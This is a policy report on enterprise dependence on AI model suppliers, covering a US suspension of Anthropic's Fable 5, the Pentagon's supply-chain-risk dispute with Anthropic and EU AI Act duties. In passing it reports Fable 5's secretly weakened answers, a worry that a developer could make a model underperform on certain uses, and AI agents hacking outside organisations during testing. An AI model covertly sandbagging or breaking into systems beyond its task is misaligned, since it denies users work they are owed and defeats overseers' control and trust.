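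The comparison group controls for anything that affected all programmers at the time. Suppose projects accepted 93% of the Fable 5 users' changes while they had the model and 91% while they did not, and the comparison group's share fell from 92% to 91.4% over the same days. The Fable 5 users' share fell by 2 points and the comparison group's by 0.6, so losing the model would account for the other 1.4 points.

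Those percentages are invented, but the 1.4-point effect is the one Hua found. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. The programmers did not slow down either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the launch and 5.0 during the suspension. Three quarters of their labelled pull requests during the suspension named Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of programming tasks.

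The measure has weaknesses. Projects were accepting more than nine in ten changes before the launch, so a better model had little room to raise the rate. Programmers merged their own work in 95% of a sample of 2,019 pull requests, usually without anyone else's approval, so acceptance shows that the programmer was satisfied, not that the code was good. The method also produced a 2.6-point difference between the weeks before the launch and the suspension, two periods when nobody had Fable 5. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is larger than the effect the study was designed to measure.

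Anthropic's sales fit these results, since customers evidently did not leave the company over the suspension. Its revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, but revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by July, up from $47 billion in May, according to Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. The payments company Ramp, which tracks what American businesses buy, found that the share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 points to 42.4% in June (*Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026).

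Many did not return to Fable 5, though. In Hua's group, 27% of pull requests named it in the first two weeks of July, compared with 82% before the suspension. In the month after Fable 5's return, it made up 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Hammond's sources mostly blame its price and say older models handle most work well enough. Fear of another withdrawal may have played some part, but analysts and investors considered it secondary by August.

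These figures cover businesses and programmers in general, so they could miss serious harm to a few. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order because it disarmed the people who defend computer systems. Their argument is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that older models could do the same tasks. If Opus 4.8 finds the same flaws, defenders lost little when they went back to it. The approved partners who used Mythos 5 had a better case, because Anthropic considers it the best model at finding and exploiting flaws, and they had no equal substitute. Some American partners waited two weeks for its return, and foreign partners waited longer.

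Timing also limited the damage. Forrester thinks substantial harm to large companies is unlikely because most had not yet built Fable 5 into their products. A careful bank would still have been testing it, but if the order had come a year later, it might have been using Fable 5 to sort complaints every day, with no replacement approved by its risk department. The firms most exposed in June were those whose software adopts the newest model automatically. Greenberg Traurig notes this risk in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

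### Keeping several suppliers

Forrester recommends that companies build software that can send work to a different provider, test the substitute before they need it, and list every process that depends on one named model. Companies should also ask their software vendors whether they have taken these steps. An insurer with two model suppliers could still lose its claims software if the software's vendor has only one supplier and loses access to it.

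For the insurer, this could mean sending 90% of its letters to Claude and 10% to a GPT model, and comparing the results each week. Its staff would learn how well the second model reads the letters and how it tends to behave, but the insurer would pay for two sets of prompts, two validations and two legal reviews. Greenberg Traurig warns that customer commitments, data rules and industry regulations may all require a new review before a company switches, and advises keeping a record of when access stopped and which model replaced it. Without that record, the insurer could not later say which model had advised on a claim.

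A second supplier also needs enough spare capacity. Windsurf had other sources of Claude, but they could not meet its demand within a week. If thousands of companies name the same fallback, they will all turn to it at the same time when they lose access to their main supplier.

Heavy users of AI already spread their spending among suppliers. Ramp looked at businesses that use model-serving platforms, which offer hundreds of models through one connection. Among these businesses, 85.8% also paid OpenAI, 93.2% paid Anthropic and 96.4% paid at least one of the two, so about 83% paid both. But these businesses were only 5.8% of those that pay for AI, and they spent about 23 times as much per employee as the median business. Paying two suppliers does not mean that either can take over the other's work, because a company may use one for programming and the other for customer service.

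### European independence

In June 2026 the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on digital policy, argued that the withdrawal had made the "kill switch" real. The council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) compares the withdrawal with Adobe's suspension of its services in Venezuela in 2019, after a US executive order, and with Nicolas Guillou's loss of access to American digital services when the US put him, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, under sanctions. The council wants Europe to build its own advanced models, reserve computing power for them and favour European suppliers in public purchasing.

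In the council's view, renting American models from data centres in France would not be enough, because the American company would still have to obey orders from the American government. The June order supports this, since it applied to foreign users wherever the servers were. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who had criticised Fable 5's hidden limits, told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign users from the best American models undermined the government's own programme to export American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

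Forrester rejects simply moving to a non-American provider, because European and Chinese models are subject to their own governments' controls. A French insurer that replaced Claude with a French model would depend on the French government instead of the American one, which it may well prefer because it has political and legal recourse in France. An American insurer would gain nothing from the same move. Forrester does suggest using providers in other regions as a backup. The argument for this is stronger, because two governments would have to act before the customer lost access to both providers.

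### Open-weight models

Nobody else can switch off a model that a customer runs on its own machines. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets any business download and use it, and advertised access without borders, according to Lawfare. Z.ai must have built the model long before, but the order gave it a selling point. The share of businesses using model-serving platforms, which Ramp uses as a rough indicator of open-model use, rose only gradually, from 4.5% in January to 5.8% in June and 6.1% in July.

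Running a model itself also gives a deployer much of the oversight it lacks with a rented one. The version stays the same until the deployer replaces it. The deployer can log every request, read the model's full reasoning, repeat an old test years later and let an independent auditor examine the model itself. But it loses the provider's view across many customers and has to detect misuse of its accounts on its own. It also can't tell from the downloaded parameters what data the developer used to train the model.

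Many users of open models rent them from a host. They can move the same model to another host, but they still depend on each host's logs and honesty, and a government can give orders to hosts.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that open models were only a few months behind the best closed ones by the summer of 2026, though Ramp measures spending, not ability.

Whether a cheaper but weaker open model saves money depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a rented model completes 85% of a company's programming tasks at $1 each, an open model completes 65% at $0.10 each, and a person has to repair each failed task for *c* dollars. The average costs are

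Rented model: 1 + 0.15 × *c*

Open model: 0.10 + 0.35 × *c*

The two models cost the same per task when *c* is $4.50. If a programmer needs ten minutes to repair a failure, at a cost of $15, a task costs $3.25 with the rented model and $5.35 with the open one. If a program can detect the failure and try again, the open model is cheaper. The gap may also matter less in ordinary work than in tests. Hua found no gain in accepted changes from newer models that scored 5 to 18 points higher, probably because programmers mostly gave them tasks that the older models could already do.

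The insurer would also have to pay for machines. Suppose suitable servers and someone to look after them cost $30,000 a month, while a comparable rented model costs $2 per million tokens. A million letters a month, at 3,000 tokens each, would cost $6,000 on the rented model, so the insurer would pay five times as much to run its own. The two options would cost the same at five million letters a month. The insurer could instead download and test an open model and rent servers only in an emergency, but servers might not be available that week.

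### Would more suppliers have helped?

| | Windsurf, 2025 | Fable 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The US government, though Anthropic extended the ban to everyone |
| Notice | Less than a week | None |
| Who lost access | One company, and mainly its free and trial users | Every customer |
| What remained | Some Claude capacity from other hosts, users' own keys, Gemini | Older Claude models, rivals' models, open-weight models |
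| How it ended | Direct access to a newer Claude after about six weeks | Full return after 19 days |

A customer can bargain with a provider, offer it more money or complain to a competition authority. When a government orders the provider to cut off access, the provider's goodwill helps little, and standard contracts let the provider suspend the service without compensating the customer. The customer is left with political pressure. On 18 June members of Congress asked the Commerce Department who would decide when access could return and whether the department had sent, or planned to send, similar letters to other developers, according to a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

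More suppliers would have helped Windsurf if programmers had liked their models as much as Claude. But the number of suppliers matters less than whether they compete with their customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell programming tools, so each has a reason to refuse to supply a rival toolmaker. Windsurf's position was unusual, since a hospital or an insurer does not compete with its model supplier.

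Losing Fable 5 caused little trouble because good alternatives existed, including other Anthropic models. The order covered two models and left GPT-5.5 on sale, but the next order might cover more. Anthropic argued that the standard applied to Fable 5 would halt nearly every new release in the industry, because every safeguard has narrow weaknesses. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees the episode as the start of a licensing system for the most powerful American models. Under such a system, a bank with three American suppliers could lose the newest model from each.

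A hypothetical example shows how much it matters that suppliers are under the same government. Suppose that in a given year each supplier has a 5% chance of cutting a customer off for its own reasons, and the US government has a 2% chance of blocking all the American models the customer uses.

| The customer's suppliers | Chance of losing all of them in a year |
|---|---|
| One American provider | 6.9% |
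| Two American providers | 2.2% |
| Three American providers | 2.0% |
| One American provider and a tested open-weight model on its own machines | 0.3% |

The last row assumes a 5% chance that the customer's own machines fail, independently of everything else. A second American supplier removes most of the risk from a provider's own decisions. A third adds almost no protection, because the remaining risk is an order that affects all three. The open-weight model does better, even though it may be weaker, if it can do the work.

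A future order might also treat customers differently according to where they are from. Forrester expects that providers may start to collect their users' nationality, because this would have let Anthropic block foreigners and keep serving Americans. In June, American companies lost Fable 5 too, and their complaints probably helped to bring it back. If providers can sort users by nationality, a European insurer could lose its model while its American competitors keep theirs and have much less reason to object.

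## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

The US government, which cut off Fable 5 in June 2026 as a regulator, is also a Claude customer. Earlier that year, the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War) tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the department could use the model. Few customers are richer or more powerful, so the Pentagon was better placed than almost any other to make a provider change its terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security, which no ordinary customer can do.

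### The two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was already looser than its policy for companies, and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person's approval.

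In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two.

In a memo on AI strategy on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all suppliers by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI or Google would therefore also need an exception to keep a limit stricter than the law.

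Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which treated Claude as dangerous, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which treated it as indispensable. The Act lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential to national security.

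Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

### Who should decide how the military uses a model

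Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Voters can hold elected leaders, but not a software company, accountable for how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, also had a practical objection. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. An officer facing incoming missiles would hardly have time for such a call.

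Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government in the case, puts the argument more moderately. He writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits reflected how Claude behaves and fails, and he did not question the department's military expertise. Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to make lethal decisions without a person involved. If a model identifies 1,000 targets a week and is right 99% of the time, it makes ten mistakes a week. If a person checks every target and catches eight of those mistakes, two lead to attacks instead of ten.

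Anthropic believed that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers never considered. A record of one car passing one camera reveals little, but a model could combine millions of such records to trace a person's movements. If no law forbids this, an "any lawful use" clause permits it. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

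Both sides could therefore claim to defend human oversight. The Pentagon wanted its own officials to make every decision, with no company in the chain of command. Anthropic wanted a person to stay involved in decisions to kill, and wanted the developer, which knew the model's weaknesses, to be able to rule out some uses. The Pentagon could have kept Anthropic out of its operations and still promised that a person would approve each attack, but it would not make that promise to a supplier. Anthropic's position also has a problem, because if developers may set limits on an army, those with bad judgement may do so too.

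The limits were weaker than a veto because they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from a leak or from the Pentagon. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation. He did not identify any step the company took to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

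Rozenshtein, who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, still accepts that Claude raises some concerns about the vendor's reliability from the government's point of view.

### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
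| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas, Neomi Rao and Karen Henderson |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation and the orders of 27 February | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Next step | Appeal by the government expected | Anthropic's request for a rehearing |

Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or secretly add unwanted functions. Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms, and she saw no basis for suspecting it would turn to sabotage. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond first.

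The timing strengthened Anthropic's case. On 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, Michael wrote the four-page memo justifying it. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin did not order the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's terms or to keep using Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In the Washington case, Anthropic's lawyer likewise argued that a government that dislikes a model can decline to buy it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

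The appeals judges in Washington gave the Pentagon more latitude from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had stayed within his powers under the 2018 act and the Constitution, because it was his responsibility to balance the risks of new technology. Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

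The two rulings are partly compatible because they concern different laws. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) describes a filing in which the government made this point after losing in California. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because both cases concern the same dispute and only Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

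### Influence over a model as a security risk

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. But Anthropic gave evidence that once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before the Pentagon approves it. The government did not dispute this account. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter future models before delivery to reflect the company's moral views.

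This argument starts from the fact that only Anthropic trains Claude. Outsiders cannot read a model's hidden tendencies from its parameters, and testers can try only the situations they think of. A developer that objects to certain uses could make its model perform badly at them, and the customer might find out only during an operation. On this view, the Pentagon can act before it has evidence that Anthropic has done so. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

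The worry about testing has some technical support, since researchers have shown that testing a model's visible answers cannot reliably establish how it will behave after an update. Fable 5's hidden limits came three months after the designation, so they cannot have justified it, but they show that a developer may secretly weaken some answers and believe it has good reasons.

The argument applies to every developer. OpenAI and Google train their own models too, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining issue was trust, and the Pentagon's stated reasons for distrusting Anthropic were largely the company's public criticism and its questions about how the military used Claude. If open disagreement makes a supplier look dangerous, suppliers have a reason to hide their objections. Customers would then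 be worse off, because they can't plan around limits they don't know about.

Technology companies fear the precedent set by the D.C. Circuit's ruling. CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

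On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's petition argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The request was still pending in November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case. Its evidence is that the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, which is a small sample for a forecast.

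### How hard Claude was to replace

Claude was well established in the government by early 2026. The Pentagon's security agency had cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Defence contractors had also built Claude into their own products, or used it to create them, so removing it meant changing software that the Pentagon had bought from other companies.

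On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September. He also applied the ban to defence companies' contracts. This deadline is the best public evidence of the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic. A customer that believes its supplier is hostile would normally want to drop it at once, but the Pentagon gave itself six months and expected Anthropic to keep serving it during that time. By comparison, Anthropic promises ordinary customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model.

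The 180 days may still overstate the difficulty, since nobody had to prove that the work would take that long. Civilian agencies moved much faster:

- The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately.
- The Treasury had no Anthropic models left in its systems within about a week.
- The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March was still telling staff to work out what depended on it and what could replace it.
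- One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

An agency can quickly block a chatbot that is one of several available, but replacing a model inside a military system is a different task. The speed of the civilian removals also does not show whether the agencies' work suffered.

Lin suspended the orders on 26 March, interrupting this experiment before the six months were up. She did not stop the Pentagon from moving to other suppliers. The second designation also stayed in force, and the law firm A&O Shearman warned that contractors still had duties under it. Her August order contains no estimate of what it would cost the government to replace Claude. Anthropic estimated that if the measures took full effect, it would lose 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026. It could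 probably have survived those losses, since its total revenue was many times larger. A supplier that relied on the Pentagon for most of its income would have found it much harder to refuse.

OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater", in a memo that The Information published. He was criticising a rival on the day he lost a major customer, so his claim alone is weak evidence. Lin's order does not set out OpenAI's terms, and leaves open whether OpenAI accepted the uses that Anthropic had refused or found wording acceptable to both sides. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

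Parts of the government soon wanted to use Anthropic's models again. In April, according to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying its Mythos model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. This suggests that a shortage of equally good alternatives mattered more to these agencies than the designation.

### What ordinary deployers can and cannot infer

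The Pentagon failed to remove the two limits by bargaining, even though it had other suppliers. This is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a bank that wanted a longer notice period, because Anthropic regarded these limits as part of the reason the company existed. It gave way on most of its other restrictions. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use Claude for its work. A hospital whose questions about dangerous infections trigger refusals has a similar problem, though it may not get the same attention.

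The Pentagon also had much better control of its model than most companies have.

| | Company using Claude through an API | Pentagon using an installed Claude Gov model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see prompts | The supplier may store them for the most capable models | Anthropic cannot see them |
| Changes | Anthropic can change filters and withdraw models | The model stays the same until the Pentagon approves a new one |
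| Cut-off | Anthropic can suspend the service | Anthropic cannot shut the model down |
| How Anthropic enforces forbidden uses | Contract and automatic safeguards | Contract only |

These advantages come from running the model on systems that Anthropic cannot reach, not from the Pentagon's power to punish a supplier, so a provider could in principle offer them to a bank or a hospital. Anthropic has shown that it can supply a closed model this way, but a commercial customer would still have to persuade it to do so.

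The litigation offers ordinary deployers much less. An insurer cannot label its supplier a national security risk, threaten to compel its services or tell other companies to stop buying from it. Neither court decided whether a provider may forbid certain uses in its contracts. Both cases concern how far the government may go against a supplier that refuses the government's terms, so neither gives an insurer a new way to challenge a clause it dislikes.

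The government's double role also makes it hard to judge how well the Pentagon bargained as a customer. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions about the measures, and many were worried about being associated with the company, not about Claude's quality or price. A private buyer that stopped buying from Anthropic would not have worried the company's other customers in this way.

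Hegseth's announcement seemed to forbid defence contractors from using Claude even in their accounts departments. The government later conceded that no law allowed so broad a ban. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers told Lin's court the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude in work for other customers, or even as a tool for writing software for the Pentagon's national security systems. The Pentagon could still forbid such use separately.

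After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A small engineering firm with one Pentagon contract may decide that stopping is safer than working out which uses remain legal. It would then lose a model it had tested and trusted because of a dispute between its supplier and its customer, much as Windsurf's users lost Claude over a takeover they had no part in.

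## The EU AI Act's information duties and right of complaint

Some companies in the EU can demand documentation from a model provider and complain to a regulator if they don't get it, though ordinary companies cannot blacklist a supplier as the Pentagon did. The rights to documentation and complaint come from the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a 2024 law that divides duties among the companies that develop AI, build on it and use it. Whether an insurer or a hospital has these rights depends largely on who built its software.

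### Duties along the chain

The Act's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The list includes software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness, or sets prices for life and health insurance. A program that summarises claims letters is probably not on the list, so an insurer could use one without taking on these duties.

Suppose an employer buys hiring software from a vendor that built it on one of OpenAI's models.

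| Company | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Document the model for companies that build on it | 53(1)(b) |
| OpenAI | Give authorities a fuller technical file on request | 53(1)(a) |
| OpenAI | Report serious incidents to the authorities, if the model is among the most capable | 55(1)(c) |
| OpenAI and the vendor | Agree in writing on the information, access and help the vendor needs | 25(4) |
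| Vendor | Build in logging and human control, and supply instructions | 12–14 |
| Employer | Supervise and monitor the system, and keep its logs | 26 |
| Employer | Explain decisions to the applicants they affect | 86 |

The employer must follow the vendor's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and alert the vendor and the authorities.

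The employer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. If the vendor stores the logs on its own servers and the contract gives the employer no copy, the employer has nothing to keep. The duty therefore gives customers no more control over logs than they already have. The vendor likewise cannot log any reasoning that OpenAI withholds.

OpenAI's documentation has to give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, such as the tasks the model suits, its acceptable uses, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The list leaves out test results, advance notice of changes and reports of incidents. Test results go into the technical file for the authorities. Developers of free, open-source models do not have to provide this documentation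 unless the model is among the most capable, so a company that runs its own small model gains control over it but may lose the right to this information.

The written agreement could fill some of these gaps, since it must cover what the vendor needs to comply with the Act. But the Act protects trade secrets and does not require OpenAI to negotiate with each vendor. OpenAI could probably meet the duty with one standard annex to its usual terms.

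A company can also become a provider by accident. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 treats the employer as the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's developer must help with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the developer's usage policy may therefore be enough to leave the employer with a provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

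### The code of practice

The Act describes model providers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that Meta refused to sign. xAI initially signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show by other means that they comply.

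The transparency chapter contains a standard documentation form that marks which items go to downstream providers and which only to the authorities.

| Subject | What downstream providers get | What only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Model name, versions, release date | |
| Size | A range | A more exact figure |
| Use | Acceptable uses, suitable systems, how to connect the model | |
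| Training data | Type and origin | How the company obtained, selected and checked it |
| Resources | | Computing power and energy used in training |

The form also asks for evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. This can be a hash for a model that customers download, or the web address of the service for a rented model. The address stays the same when the developer changes the model behind it.

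Signatories must publish contact details for requests and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model or to meet its own duties, the signatory must answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The hiring vendor could therefore ask OpenAI in writing whether a known weakness affects CVs in Polish and expect a reply within two weeks. The employer can ask the vendor to pass on the answer, but it has no right under the code to ask OpenAI directly.

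### Who may complain, and about what

Article 89(2) lets a downstream provider complain about a model provider to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. Complaints can cover only Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These articles deal with documentation, copyright, the public summary of training data and, for the most capable models, risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. The complainant must give its name, explain why it qualifies and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the claim.

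Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* defines a downstream provider as the provider of an AI system that integrates a model. The Act also counts a company as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service for its own use. An insurer whose programmers connected Claude to its claims software therefore seems to qualify as a downstream provider, even if it sells no software. An insurer that bought similar software from a vendor does not qualify, even though it sends the same kind of letter to the same model.

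Companies that merely use AI can instead rely on Article 85, which lets any person or company complain about an AI system. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the AI Act?* notes that complainants apparently don't have to show a special interest. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts only complaints about systems that the AI Office alone supervises, and it excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. PPC Land explains that, with some exceptions, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

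| How the company uses the model | Right to the model's documentation | Complaint about the model provider | Complaint about the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use the ChatGPT or Claude app | No | No | To the AI Office |
| It buys a vendor's software built on the model | No, but the vendor has it | No, but the vendor can complain | To a national authority |
| It builds its own software on the API | Probably | Probably, to the AI Office | It is itself the provider |

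National authorities may not be ready for these complaints. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU countries had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to an article in the Chinese business press (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Downstream providers also have reasons not to complain. PPC Land notes that the model provider can obtain access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps complainants' personal data for ten years after closing a case. A vendor whose product works well only on Claude would be accusing a supplier that can end its contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, while a vendor with three workable models risks much less. The right to complain is therefore weakest where vendors have the fewest suppliers to choose from. Individuals who work with model providers can report them anonymously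 through a separate whistleblower tool, but a company cannot.

The Commission treats complaints as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many downstream providers have used the channel since it opened in summer 2026.

### Dates and enforcement so far

The EU postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to start. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The new dates for high-risk systems below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

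| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties, for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to investigate and fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Model providers' duties, for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

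For 16 months, the Commission can fine OpenAI for withholding documentation, while the employer has no duty under Article 26 to supervise the hiring software. The Article 25 requirement for written agreements is also postponed. OpenAI will never have to meet the documentation duty for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because it has until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025 and will shut these two down in January 2027.

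The Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order changes and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). A recall would protect the public but would also cut off customers, much as the American order on Fable 5 did.

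Public enforcement has so far consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. He writes that the Office now expects providers to have their documentation ready. The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, it did not send requests to some developers with whom it had already held close talks.

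In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research done before a model is released. If they are right, a developer could keep quiet about a serious failure during testing even if customers later rent the same model.

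*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. The answers go to the Commission, and the Act gives customers no right to see them.

The authorities also depend on what companies disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, 高 reports. Three research and campaign groups have urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, because the most demanding duties rest on self-declarations. The AI Office had 140 staff before its new powers took effect, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office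 work on AI safety*.

### What the duties would have changed

The documentation duty already applied when Anthropic released Fable 5 with hidden limits in June 2026, though the Commission could not yet enforce it. A start-up that had built a programming tool on Fable 5 could have argued that it needed to know about deliberately weakened answers because they were a limitation. Anthropic could have replied that its system card disclosed the limits. The start-up would have had a stronger case for asking what work the limits covered, which Anthropic had not defined. Under the code, it could have expected an answer within 14 days.

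The duty would have helped less when Claude Code got worse, because the faults were in the tool and Anthropic did not know about all of them. A formal question from several companies might still have led Anthropic to investigate sooner.

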